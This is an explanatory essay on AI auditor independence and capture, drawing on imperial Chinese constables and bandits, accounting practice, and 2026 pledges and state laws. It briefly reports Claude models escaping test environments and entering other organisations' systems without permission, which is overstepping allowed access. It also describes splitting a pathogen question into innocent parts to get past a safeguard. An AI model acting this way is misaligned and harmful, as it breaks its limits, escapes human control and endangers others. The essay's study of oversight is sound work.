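# Whether independent AI auditors can stay independent of the developers they inspect: lessons from Chinese policing and modern auditing

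## What AI auditors do and what independence means

In an AI audit, an outside person or organisation examines an AI developer (a company that builds AI models) and reports a judgement to people who cannot inspect it themselves. The auditor may test the models, inspect the company's safety practices, or do both. So far, a few non-profit groups and government institutes have done most of this work, on a small scale. But SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and, as Stan noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026), there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Each company will choose its own auditor, which raises the question of whether that auditor can tell the public something the company would rather keep quiet.

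The worry about independence is much older than AI. Imperial China barred officials from serving in their home areas, where relatives and friends could pressure them, and accountants have argued for decades about whether audit firms can be independent of the clients who pay them.

### What an audit can examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what an AI audit might cover. It is a proposal whose lead author runs AVERI, an institute that campaigns for such audits. The paper distinguishes verification, which means confirming a particular claim (for instance, that a company ran its own release checks before a launch), from evaluation, which means measuring something (such as how much help a model can give a would-be hacker). An audit can include both, but it has to be systematic, rest on evidence and end in an assurance that somebody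 else can use.

Auditors can look for dangerous abilities by giving the model private sets of tasks on hacking, biology or manipulation, which the developer has not seen and so cannot have trained the model to pass. They can test safeguards by switching off the filters that block harmful requests, to learn what the model can do without them, then switching the filters back on and trying to get round them, which testers call red-teaming. They can also assess whether a thief could copy the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. This is closer to ordinary computer-security work. To check internal procedures, auditors read release checklists and decision records and interview staff, because people may not follow the written policy in the week before a launch.

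Testing a model is therefore different from auditing an organisation, and a good result on one can mislead about the other. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor is right about the thing examined but wrong about the company. A developer runs many models at once, and an auditor who approves the flagship product may never see an internal tool with far wider permissions. Engineers can change a filter or connect a new tool the day after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm inside an agent, a program that carries out many steps without supervision. A company may also put strong safeguards on its public service but store the model's weights carelessly, so that a thief could run the stolen model without those safeguards.

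Most outside work is still model testing. As of January 2026, the same researchers knew of no explicit third-party assessment of a leading developer's safety culture. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The costs they give are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | What auditors can catch | What they still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
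| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Some honest mistakes; evidence of a serious effort to comply | Most of what the company tells them |
| 2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Negligence, favourable results picked from a larger set, gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | That the areas sampled are typical and the company is not actively deceiving them |
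| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment and corner-cutting | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | That nobody has found a wholly new way to evade the checks |

When the proposal appeared, no one had achieved more than the first level, and the proposal described the fourth as infeasible. At the first level, even a fully independent auditor can be fooled, because the method consists largely of accepting what the company says.

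### Who does the checking

Developers do most of the assessment of their own models. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the leading developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes a two-stage process in which internal teams assess first what a model can do and then whether the safeguards suffice. Outsiders may confirm or supplement the results "where appropriate". Internal teams know the systems best, but they work for a company that wants to release them. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, told a workshop that the standard practice is that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. Some companies call their internal audit departments independent because they do not answer to the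 product teams. Brundage and colleagues rightly reject the label, because a department cannot be independent of the firm that employs it. The White House accord also separates internal and external review, with an internal team to check the controls and an external auditor or evaluator to assess them again, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

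A hired partner is neither part of the company nor fully independent of it. For example, a developer may hire a security consultancy to attack a model before release. The consultancy follows the developer's brief, reports to the developer and often helps fix the flaws it finds. The work is useful, but outsiders learn only what the developer chooses to share. Doing this work also disqualifies the partner from some later work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a firm that helps design a company's safety controls, then agrees to a narrow scope, tests those same controls and issues a favourable report. Such a firm is assessing its own work, and a customer may mistake its limited finding for an endorsement of the whole system.

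A third party forms its own judgement and owes that judgement to people outside the company. It can still be a third party if the company pays it, as companies pay financial auditors, because its status depends on who sets the questions and who is entitled to the answer. But the label can make an evaluator sound more independent than it is. In one passage, Brundage and colleagues treat third-party statements as free of conflicts of interest more or less by definition. They describe current practice better in another passage, where they report that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding.

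Several kinds of organisation now do third-party audits. METR, which employs between 21 and 50 people, is a non-profit evaluator (the usual word for an auditor that mainly tests models). It reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might commit sabotage. METR's staff saw evaluation results and descriptions of safeguards, and Brundage and colleagues count the review among the first audits to reach the lowest of their audit levels. Irregular, a commercial tester, evaluated the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.

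Assurance firms come from a different tradition, that of accountancy and security certification. One of them, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and is run by the same Desai who wants minimum qualifications for assessors. Her firm would presumably meet them, so she has a commercial interest in what she recommends. Her description of the field is still fair. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers work, assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence, and neither skill qualifies anyone to judge a whole developer.

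Governments have also built institutes to test AI. The largest, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and it has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. With its American counterpart, it found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Ten members, including the European Union, Japan and Kenya, belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Government institutes do not need developers' fees, but they do need developers' cooperation, and even state bodies run short of access. UK AISI passes on the French institute's advice to evaluators about what to put first when time, computing power, access and expertise are all limited. Governments also care how the industry fares. The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) calls third-party evaluators "crucial to supporting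 trusted adoption of advanced AI", and a body that wants adoption has some reason to prefer favourable findings.

### The three parties to an audit

Every audit involves someone who relies on the report, someone who writes it and someone whose conduct it describes. In AI, those who rely on the report include customers, investors, insurers, regulators and the developer's own board. They need an auditor to examine the evidence on their behalf because it is secret, often for good reason. For example, a developer that published the details of its security would help thieves.

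Financial auditing has the same structure. Managers prepare the accounts, an outside accountant checks them, and shareholders rely on the accountant's opinion. Brundage and colleagues compare a company's accounts to a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's properties and risks. They also borrow the accounting principle that an auditor's duty to investors and the public outranks any duty to the client.

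An auditor's ordinary relationship with a developer makes this principle hard to follow. The people who rely on the report are many and scattered, and most never meet the auditor. The developer is a single organisation that is present every day and controls the building, the computers and usually the contract. Readers need an auditor because they can't easily judge the work themselves, so they are slow to notice when its quality slips. Outsiders are also more credible than a company reporting on itself, but they often lack the company's full knowledge. Working more closely with the company is the obvious remedy, but it puts their independence at risk, and no arrangement quite removes this difficulty.

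### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants distinguish two kinds of independence. Auditors are independent in fact when their judgement is free from influence, so that they reach the conclusion the evidence supports and would have reached the opposite one if the evidence had supported that. They are independent in appearance when they have no ties that would make an informed outsider doubt that freedom, such as shares in the company, a recent job there, or a fee they depend on to survive.

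Independence in fact and independence in appearance do not always coincide. An auditor who owns shares in a developer may still write a harsh and accurate report, while one with no recorded ties may soften every finding out of timidity. The truth of a report depends on independence in fact, but that is a state of mind nobody can inspect, whereas fees, shareholdings and past employers leave records. Rules on independence therefore deal mostly with appearance. This is a reasonable compromise, since ties do make bias more likely and readers have little else to go on, but it means that an auditor can satisfy every rule and still not be independent. Desai insists that auditors must demonstrate their independence, but the only direct evidence of independence in fact is a record of unwelcome findings, which a new profession has had little time to build.

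### Capture and its four routes

An inspector is captured when they come to serve the interests of those they inspect. Capture can involve bribery, which is a deal both sides knowingly make, but it can also happen without any deal, and the inspector may sincerely believe that nothing has changed. Money, personal ties, dependence for information and fear of retaliation can all lead to capture. It is useful to distinguish these causes because a rule that blocks one can leave the others open.

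Payment can compromise an auditor's independence because the auditor hopes for more work from the same client. The standard example is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. It paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, ordinary fees of about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. According to Brundage and colleagues, the consulting meant that Andersen audited work it had helped to design, and the firm's internal incentives favoured keeping the client satisfied. In AI, philanthropy and developers each pay part of the cost of outside assessment. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls the philanthropic money unpredictable and insufficient, which gives evaluators reason to look to developers for the rest. A contract that pays the same whatever the result is only a limited safeguard, because the auditor can still expect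 the next contract to depend on this report.

Personal ties can weaken an auditor's independence even when no money is involved. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors who work alongside a developer's employees get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Friday and enjoy it, and soon find that criticising the company means criticising people who are almost friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both were predicting the effects of a proposal to place evaluators inside developers, and neither offered measurements, though Chiodo was drawing on long experience as an auditor.

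Dependence for information is subtler, since it can distort the report without affecting the auditor's motives. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* says that how much access an evaluator receives "ends up shaping the entire methodology". An auditor who sees only what the developer selects will come to see the company roughly as the company sees itself. Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents is as helpless as one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. He is probably right, but talking to staff is also how auditors become friends with them.

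Evaluators may fear that a developer will retaliate after an audit. It can decline to renew a contract or shut the evaluator out of the next model, and it may be able to take legal action against a tester who broke its terms of use. These possibilities can put pressure on an evaluator even if the developer never makes a threat. Brundage and colleagues write that evaluators "may face implicit pressure" to avoid findings that put their access at risk. They infer this from the incentives and name no evaluator who gave in, though several of them work for evaluators and are describing their own position.

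An invented case shows how these pressures combine. A non-profit with fifteen staff takes no money from AI developers, and none of its staff own shares in one. A developer gives it three weeks to test an unreleased model. With four days left, a tester finds that the safeguard against questions about dangerous pathogens fails in about one attempt in ten if the user splits the question into innocent-looking parts. She tells the developer's safety lead, whom she likes and used to work with. He sincerely assures her that a separate system monitors accounts for this pattern and would catch it. He sends a one-page summary, and there is no time to ask for the logs. Her director remembers that the next model is due in two months and that the developer doesn't have to invite them back. The published report describes the safeguards as "robust under most tested conditions, with further layers of protection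 in place". Both the tester and the safety lead think the wording is fair. A hospital deciding whether to buy the model reads that sentence and doesn't learn that the tester got past the safeguard in about one attempt in ten.

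## What Chinese records show about officers who dealt with criminals

No traceable count supports the widely repeated online claim that corrupt officers featured in about one in four Chinese court cases, taking bribes to ignore crimes or even helping the criminals. Officers also supposedly put their effort into building a social network that included criminals when they should have been preventing crime. People who repeat the claim usually place it in "ancient China", next to a description of prefects, the officials who ran large districts, but the figure concerns neither antiquity nor prefects. If it were true, it would give a rough idea of what happens when inspectors live among the people they inspect. There is better support for the idea that officers grew close to criminals, though most of it is not numerical.

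### Where the one-in-four figure comes from

The reference for the figure is a one-page notice in the *American Historical Review* from 2008. It covers *Writing and Law in Late Imperial China*, a book of essays edited by Katherine Carlitz and Robert Hegel. "Late imperial" means the Ming and Qing dynasties (1368 to 1912), so whatever the figure measures dates from 1368 or later.

The officers were constables and runners, not prefects. They were low-ranking staff of a magistrate's office who made arrests, served summonses and guarded prisoners. Head officials picked them from the local population and did not regard them as officials. The magistrate governed the county and acted as its judge and head of police, so he could punish a corrupt runner, but nobody in the county ranked above him to punish his own corruption.

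It is also unclear whether the figure describes real cases, fiction or neither, because the citation gives no archive, years or number of cases. The essays in the volume deal with both real case files and court-case fiction, a popular kind of story in which a shrewd judge sees through a false accusation and greedy underlings are stock characters. Finding a crooked runner in a quarter of archived cases would be evidence about the courts, but the same share in fiction would be evidence about what readers enjoyed.

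Rowe (2014), in *Violence in Ming-Qing China*, puts the number of murder cases that reached the Qing Board of Punishments for review in the hundreds of thousands. A historian could draw a few hundred surviving files at random, decide beforehand what counts as corruption, and report the share of files that show it. That share might not apply to lesser crimes, because higher officials reviewed murder cases more closely than petty thefts.

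The sentence about social networks has a different footnote, but it leads to the same article by Rowe. The article is about violence and doesn't mention constables who cultivated criminals. The closest passage describes food riots, in which hungry people seized grain from hoarders, sold it at what they thought was a fair price and went home. Local officials often sympathised, and Rowe writes that they concentrated on social harmony "rather than making criminal examples of hungry people". The online claim that officers built networks "instead of making examples" seems to be a garbled version of this sentence, which is about leniency towards hungry rioters and doesn't show that officials worked with gangsters. Rowe also describes bandits who lived in a rough balance with government troops and local militias, but he draws on the historian David Robinson for this, and Robinson's own work is a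 better source.

### Counting cases in two early collections

Because people associate the figure with ancient China, it is worth checking against ancient records. Two collections of legal cases survive on bamboo slips from the third and early second centuries BC. They show what such a count involves, though they are about 1,500 years too early to confirm or refute anything about the Ming.

The larger one, the *Zouyanshu*, comes from the tomb of a minor official who died around 186 BC. Its title refers to doubtful cases that lower offices submitted to higher ones for a decision. *Sex & Crime in Ancient China*, a short account from Hamburg's centre for manuscript studies (CSMC), explains that most of the *Zouyanshu*'s 22 texts are not ordinary case records, because officials referred these cases to their superiors when the law gave no answer or contradictory ones.

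*Professional Practice*, Lüdke's study of early Chinese law, describes at least seven cases in which an official abused his post. In one, a secretary used a convict as a servant at home, and the assistant in charge of convicts wrote in the register that the man was repairing a government building. The imperial court treated this as forgery, although the register was genuine and the right official had made the entry. Two more cases involve similar false records. Another official accepted a piglet and some wine, which counted as bribery. Unlike other thieves, an official who stole could not pay to avoid punishment. A prefect had a subordinate killed for not submitting to his wishes. Another prefect gave deserters light sentences when the law required death, hoping to calm a newly conquered population.

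The piglet case most clearly matches the claim about bribes. The lenient prefect helped offenders as a matter of policy, and Lüdke mentions no payment. The other five officers abused their office without doing any criminal a favour. The share is therefore about a third of the collection if any abuse of office counts, and smaller if only bribes and help to offenders count.

The second collection has 15 cases and belongs to the Yuelu Academy in Changsha, which bought the slips on the Hong Kong antique market in 2007. Looters had probably taken them from a tomb. Korolkov (2017), in *Legal Process Unearthed*, gives reasons to think they are genuine. The backs of many slips have diagonal lines and mirror-image traces of ink, which scholars first explained in 2011, four years after the purchase.

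Korolkov's table of the cases includes two with officials at fault. One, from 226 BC, is about how to add up the sentences of an official with several offences. In the other, from 222 BC, a group of conscripts had caught some bandits. Officials from elsewhere paid them 2,000 cash (copper coins) to hand the prisoners over, and then claimed the government's larger reward. The bandits ended up in custody, so the public lost only money, but the official record of who was catching bandits was false. In a further case, a culprit's relatives offered a bribe of 4,000 cash to a witness, not to an officer.

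| Count | Cases | Share | 95% interval, if the cases were a random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Zouyanshu*, any abuse of office | At least 7 of 22 | 32% | 14% to 55% |
| Yuelu manuscripts, any offence by an official | 2 of 15 | 13% | 2% to 40% |
| The nearest a collection of 22 can come to one in four | 5 of 22 | 23% | 8% to 45% |

Over many random samples, 95% intervals contain the true share at least 95 times in 100. With so few cases, the intervals are very wide. For example, exactly five corrupt officers in a collection of 22 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from one in twelve to nearly one in two.

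Together the two collections give nine cases in 37, or 24%. This almost exactly matches the claim, but only by accident, because it depends on counting a murder, a theft of government property and several false register entries as dealings with criminals. Someone with a small, mixed set of cases could easily arrive at a figure like one in four if they did not write down their rule for counting.

Even these wide intervals understate the uncertainty, because the cases are not a random sample. A case entered the *Zouyanshu* because it was difficult or instructive. If a constable took money to let a thief go, there was no case unless somebody found out, and then the law was usually clear enough that there was no need to ask a higher office. Ordinary corruption was therefore likely to be left out whether or not anyone discovered it.

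Other motives for selecting cases would have the opposite effect. Lüdke thinks the imperial court compiled the collection partly as a warning to officials, since it could not directly supervise offices several hundred kilometres away. He points out that investigators rebuked two prefects with the same phrase about conscientiously upholding the law. If he is right, the collection contains more bad officials than the courts ordinarily saw. The Yuelu manuscripts, however, include two reports that recommend clever investigators for promotion, and those were included because the officers did well.

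Scholars disagree about who compiled the *Zouyanshu*. Chang, in *The Property Crime Cases of Qin and Han Dynasty*, regards 20 of the 22 texts as formal judgments that served as models for judges. Anthony Barbieri-Low and Robin Yates think that legal scribes circulated and edited the cases, partly for their own entertainment. Lüdke and Korolkov find the evidence for this too weak. CSMC suggests that the tomb's owner may have compiled it himself, and notes that two of the texts feature famous judges who were long dead by then. This disagreement matters little for counting corruption, because neither a ministry nor a clerk would have chosen the cases at random.

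The share of cases involving a corrupt constable also doesn't measure the share of constables who were corrupt. Suppose a county has 100 constables and 1,000 cases, and a corrupt constable appears in 250 of them. Five constables could account for all 250 cases while the other 95 are honest, and the county could solve the problem by dismissing those five. But every constable could instead be corrupt now and then, mostly without being noticed, and then the county would need a different system.

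Emperors' own complaints are a useful check on the case collections. *Bribes and Cliques* (Bashkeev, 2023) examines the edicts of Emperor Jing of the Han dynasty, who reigned from 157 to 141 BC. He issued edicts against bribery among officials in 156 and 142 BC, and also touched on it in 145. In 156 he asked his ministers for proposals, which the chancellor and the head of the judiciary drew up. Bashkeev concludes that middle-ranking officials were merging with illegal elements who fed a shadow economy, and that the scale of this forced the emperor to respond in person, which none of his predecessors had done.

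The edicts are good evidence that the problem existed and lasted, but weaker evidence that it had grown. By Bashkeev's own count, half of the founding emperor's 22 edicts dealt with administration, mostly with putting rulers in charge of territories, while six of Emperor Jing's 14 dealt with law. Emperor Jing may have had more time to notice bribes because the empire was already assembled.

### Why constables worked with thieves

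Even honest Ming constables had practical reasons to associate with criminals, the most basic being that they needed information. In a story from *The Book of Swindles*, Zhang Yingyu's early seventeenth-century collection of cautionary tales, a constable looking for a thief tempts another known thief with a staged opportunity, arrests him, and uses his knowledge of the trade to work out who committed the earlier theft. The helper still faces punishment for robbery, but a lighter one. The story is evidence that readers would have found the trick believable, not a record of a case. Modern detectives use informants in a similar way.

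A constable who uses thieves as informants has to leave some of them free, because an informant in prison hears nothing new. After a few years, he has acquaintances whose arrest would make his own job harder, even if he has never taken a bribe from them.

Many of these acquaintances would not have looked like criminals. Most people who handled stolen goods had lawful jobs as porters, pedlars, pawnbrokers or teahouse keepers. Butchers were useful to cattle thieves because an owner could not recognise his cow once it had been cut into meat. Such people heard a great deal, and they could threaten to turn a robber in. A constable who wanted to know what was happening in the county had good reason to drink tea with them, and it was in their interest to stay on good terms with him.

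The second pressure was the deadline for making an arrest, which was usually thirty days for Ming officers. A constable faced a beating if he missed it and could hope for promotion if he met it. This made sense as a remedy for constables who dawdled or took bribes to let thieves go, but the magistrate could see whether a prisoner had arrived much more easily than whether he was the right man. As the deadline approached, a constable with friends among the thieves could ask them for a name, and a gang might well give up a minor member or an outsider to be left in peace. A constable who had kept his distance from criminals had nobody to ask, so he was more likely to be punished.

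The older records show what such incentives can lead to. The officials of 222 BC bought their prisoners. In a case of cattle theft in the *Zouyanshu*, a man under torture falsely named an acquaintance as his accomplice. The investigators then tortured the acquaintance too, instead of checking the alibi that later cleared him at a retrial. Rowe reports a larger example from the White Lotus rebellion, around 1800, when the Qing state relied on private militias. The militias profited by claiming victories over rebel armies that were increasingly imaginary. One historian has argued that the war might otherwise have ended years earlier.

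A runner's official wage was too low to live on, so he depended largely on fees from the people he dealt with, for instance when he delivered a summons. An officer who lives on fees gains more from someone who pays him every month than from someone he arrests once, so he has a reason to let a gambling house stay open. Sheriffs in colonial America also lived on fees, mostly from collecting taxes, and many of them neglected crime as a result. Governments have tried to fix this problem by raising salaries, with mixed success.

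Finally, runners were local men, while magistrates came from elsewhere because the rule of avoidance barred them from serving at home. A magistrate moved on after a few years, but his runners stayed. A runner knew which families were feuding, and the man named on the warrant might be his cousin. The magistrate had little time to learn such things himself. Rowe writes that lawsuits took up more of a magistrate's day than anything else, and increasingly so. The magistrate therefore had to trust much of what his runners told him.

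Fixing one of these pressures could also make another worse. Constables from outside the county would have had fewer relatives there, but they would have needed informants even more. Stricter deadlines made constables work harder but also drove them towards people who could supply a quick arrest. A magistrate who forbade his men to mix with criminals would have caught fewer of them. It is hard to see how any single rule could have fixed this, and even an honest magistrate might have ignored his constables' dealings with criminals.

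### Bandits and their patrons around Beijing

The best-documented ties between officers and criminals involved officers who ranked well above constables. *Banditry and the Subversion of State Authority in China* (Robinson, 2000) begins with a clerk called Shi Huizong, who in the summer of 1468 was delivering tax silver from the south-eastern province of Fujian to Beijing, a journey of nearly a thousand miles. At Huoxian, a prosperous canal town less than 25 miles from the capital, armed bandits took the silver, his luggage, his silks and his travel money.

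Officials from the provinces of Zhejiang and Jiangxi complained of similar robberies in Beijing, even though the city, which then had 800,000 to a million people, was surrounded by garrisons. They added that the robbers often included imperial troops from those garrisons.

The soldiers were well placed for banditry. Bandits in the region typically robbed on horseback, and the army had horses and weapons. In some places the troops lived among ordinary people, who could buy what they stole. Peasants in the districts of Baoding and Hejian bought army horses and cattle, and helped hide stolen animals in return for a share of the profit. A constable investigating the thefts would have found that the thieves were soldiers and the receivers were respectable farmers, and neither would have wanted to talk to him.

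Robinson's book *Bandits, Eunuchs, and the Son of Heaven* (2001) traces these connections to the palace. Robinson writes that in 1509 the eunuch Zhang Zhong, a personal servant and companion of the emperor, brought the emperor a visitor, Zhang Mao, a bandit from Wen'an, south of the capital. According to seventeenth-century chroniclers, the eunuch had adopted Zhang Mao as a sworn younger brother. When a general in Hejian kept defeating Zhang Mao's men, the eunuch invited both of them to dinner, introduced the bandit as his brother and asked the general to stop troubling him. He then asked Zhang Mao to leave Hejian alone. The general was afraid of the eunuch and agreed.

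Under this arrangement, the patron could expect money, the bandit had protection that no local officer would dare to challenge, and the general got a quieter district. Travellers on the roads outside Hejian lost out, because the bandits presumably went there instead.

The arrangement lasted only as long as the patron could protect his client. Intrigue between rival eunuchs led to the bandit's death, which set off the largest Chinese rebellion of the sixteenth century. Two of its leaders were brothers known as Liu Six and Liu Seven. According to the official *History of the Ming*, local authorities had earlier recruited them to help catch bandits, and they had been good at it. Then a servant of the most powerful eunuch at court demanded a bribe from them. When they did not pay, he denounced them as bandits, and officers hunted them and destroyed their homes, which turned them against the law.

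Robinson calls this world an "economy of violence". Bandits, troops and militias fought each other often, but they also traded, changed sides and kept a balance that suited most of them. Rowe accepts this account and cites Elizabeth Perry's similar finding for the Huaibei region of northern China, where men could easily move between banditry and the militias that guarded against it.

The account explains persuasively how protection worked, but it cannot show how common corruption was. The area around Beijing had an unusual concentration of soldiers, horses and palace servants. Banditry was probably worse elsewhere, since the political scientist James Tong found more of it in the southern provinces, especially Guangdong and Fujian, and in the second half of the dynasty. The scholars who wrote the official histories also despised eunuchs and had good reason to blame them after a rebellion,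 so the story of the dinner may have been embellished.

Nothing in the story suggests that the general at that dinner had been bribed or had friends among the bandits, and he had done his job well. He gave way because the bandit had a tie to a man who could ruin the general. A rule about the general's own friends and income would not have helped.

### The case for the runners

Most complaints about runners came from the educated officials above them. In *Talons and Teeth* (2000), named after an old Chinese expression for such underlings, Bradly Reed looked for the runners' side in the archive of Ba County in Sichuan. The archive preserves the working papers of a Qing magistrate's office, including disputes among the staff.

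In these papers, Reed found that the runners had their own customary rules about who could join, how to share out assignments and which fees went with which tasks. When they fell out over these rules, they took the dispute to the magistrate, who often upheld the rules. He did so even though the law strictly limited the number of runners and many of these men should not have been working there, because he could not run the county without them.

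Reed argues that officials exaggerated the corruption of their underlings. A magistrate whose office depended on irregular fees could protect his own reputation by denouncing greedy runners, and one who had bungled a case could say that his staff had misled him. If the one-in-four figure comes from officials' writings, or from stories by men of the same class, it reflects this prejudice.

Reed's argument also has limits. A rule about how runners divide the fees protects runners from each other but does little for the villager who pays. Men defending their income before a magistrate will naturally describe it as customary. Ba County is also only one county, with an unusually good archive. And Reed doesn't really answer Robinson. In *Unruly People*, a study of banditry in the southern province of Guangdong between 1760 and 1845, Antony (2016) observes that Reed and other recent historians of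 Qing law do not examine violent collective crime. A runner could follow his group's rules by charging the usual fee for a summons and still warn a gang that the soldiers were coming. Antony counts growing corruption in the bureaucracy among the troubles that began in the 1760s.

Reed establishes that taking fees outside the law is poor evidence of collusion with criminals. In an office where everyone lived on such fees, an investigator could not tell from the fees alone whether a runner was protecting robbers or feeding his family. The investigator would have had to look at what the runner did for the money.

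### How far the comparison with AI auditors goes

The constable's problem with information also applies to AI auditing, though none of the percentages above do. He needed information from thieves to catch other thieves, and an AI evaluator needs a developer's engineers to find out where the developer's safeguards are weak, because the engineers know which tests the model nearly failed. If the evaluator embarrasses them, they may say less next time, just as a constable who arrested his informant lost that source of information.

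AI evaluators also face deadlines. Readers can more easily tell whether a report arrived on time than whether the evaluator looked in the right place, and the quickest way to fill gaps in the report is to ask the developer. A tester with no ties to the developer is in a similar position to the general from Hejian if the tester's director or funder has such ties.

But building and selling AI models, unlike banditry, is lawful, and a developer may openly invite an inspector in, pay for the work and publish the result. An auditor's fee from a developer may be perfectly proper, like an accountant's from a client, whereas any money a constable took from a robber was a bribe. People would also have had reason to suspect a constable who dined with a gang leader, but an evaluator who has lunch with a safety engineer may simply be doing the job properly.

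The other major difference between constables and AI auditors is that constables could use force. A constable could arrest people, and his magistrate could order torture. Thieves had reason to fear him even when he depended on them, so he was tempted to extort money from them as well as to do them favours. AI auditors cannot arrest anyone, and they usually need the developer's consent even to look at its files. An auditor is therefore unlikely to extort money from a developer and more likely to leave things out of a report.

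In this respect the auditor is in a weaker position than the constable. The auditor also has fewer parties to depend on. There were many thieves, so a constable who fell out with one informant could look for another. Only six companies signed the White House pledge to hire an external auditor, and an evaluator who specialises in the most advanced models would have few developers left to inspect after falling out with several of them.

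## What current pledges, laws and standards require of AI auditors

Anyone setting up an AI audit, or deciding how far to trust one, first needs to know which rules apply to it. A large developer is often subject to several. OpenAI, for instance, has signed the White House pledge and the European Union's code of practice. Some American states have also begun to pass audit laws. The rules differ on who must be audited, who picks the auditor, what counts as independence, who receives the report, and what happens to a company that breaks them.

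### The White House accord

The pledge to the White House is likely to produce audits soonest. President Trump and executives from the six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. Mascellino calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump told federal agencies that day to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* uses the document's other title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures.

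The wire report *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) sets out the accord's terms in detail. Companies that train and release frontier models, the most capable ones, promise "four layers of controls and audits". They will monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, particularly for hacking, biology and chemical threats, and make sure that the models do not break into computer systems on their own. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator will then check it separately. An independent board committee will receive reports from everyone involved and see that the company fixes any problems.

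The promise about break-ins came after Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which a model got out of its test environment.

The external auditor assesses whether the company's controls "are operating as intended", in the wire report's words, but the company decides what it intends. Suppose a developer's only safeguard against chemical weapons is a filter that suspends an account after its tenth request for nerve-agent recipes. An auditor could send ten requests, see the suspension and truthfully report that the control works, without asking whether ten is a sensible limit. A good auditor would ask anyway, but a developer that disliked the question could point to the accord's wording.

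The accord also does not define "independent". The Chinese rule of avoidance was crude, but it specified where an official could not serve, and anyone who knew his birthplace and relatives could check whether he complied. Nobody can check an AI auditor against the accord in that way. If a developer hires a firm in which it owns shares, or one that designed the filter under review, critics cannot cite a clause that the developer has broken.

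The reports go to the board committee. According to the accord, the four layers together will give customers and the public confidence in the technology, yet neither group is due to receive a report. The committee is a useful reader because directors can demand explanations that outsiders cannot. But directors owe duties to the company and may have approved the release the auditor is criticising.

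The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promise. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president likewise praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. The signatories acknowledged that it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Until then, a company that fails to hire an auditor risks bad publicity and perhaps a complaint under ordinary consumer law that it misled its customers.

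### The December deadlines

The September document had no dates. The companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the White House published them on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire its external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Stan reports that the companies only "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee by then to review compliance.

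This order is awkward for the auditor, who may sign a contract a month before the developer settles the standards for the audit. If the contract fixes the scope in December, the controls the auditor agreed to examine may look quite different by February. If it leaves the scope open, the two sides will negotiate it after the auditor has turned down other work and hired staff for the job. Either way, the auditor would be in a stronger position if the standards came first.

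The companies also set a deadline only for hiring an auditor, which is easier to meet than a deadline for finishing an audit. A company could announce a well-known auditor on 30 December, get good publicity at once, and still have no finished report in 2028 without breaking its pledge. The companies did not promise to repeat the audit either, although developers release new models every few months.

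The missing definition leaves each company free to write its own. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published about two weeks after the signing, gives part of one. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally. It has started to give a team from METR access like that of its own employees. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, which goes further than the accord's requirement that a report reach the board committee. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biological-risk specialist, and the consultancy Accenture.

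These terms are sensible, but Anthropic chose them and can change them, and the other five signatories need not adopt them. Next year, two developers may both have had an "independent assessment" but mean different things by it.

### State laws

State laws are harder to abandon. Three states passed measures on third-party AI audits in 2026, which the Transparency Coalition describes in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The group campaigns for such laws, and its experts commented on the wording of the Illinois bill and testified for the California bills, so it is well informed and pleased with the outcome.

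Illinois is the only one of the three whose new law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), requires developers of frontier models to have an independent third party audit them every year. The Act also sets rules for the auditor's access, record keeping and publication of the results. Developers must publish a framework, updated every year, that covers how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect their systems and govern themselves. They must also publish a report before they release a new or modified model.

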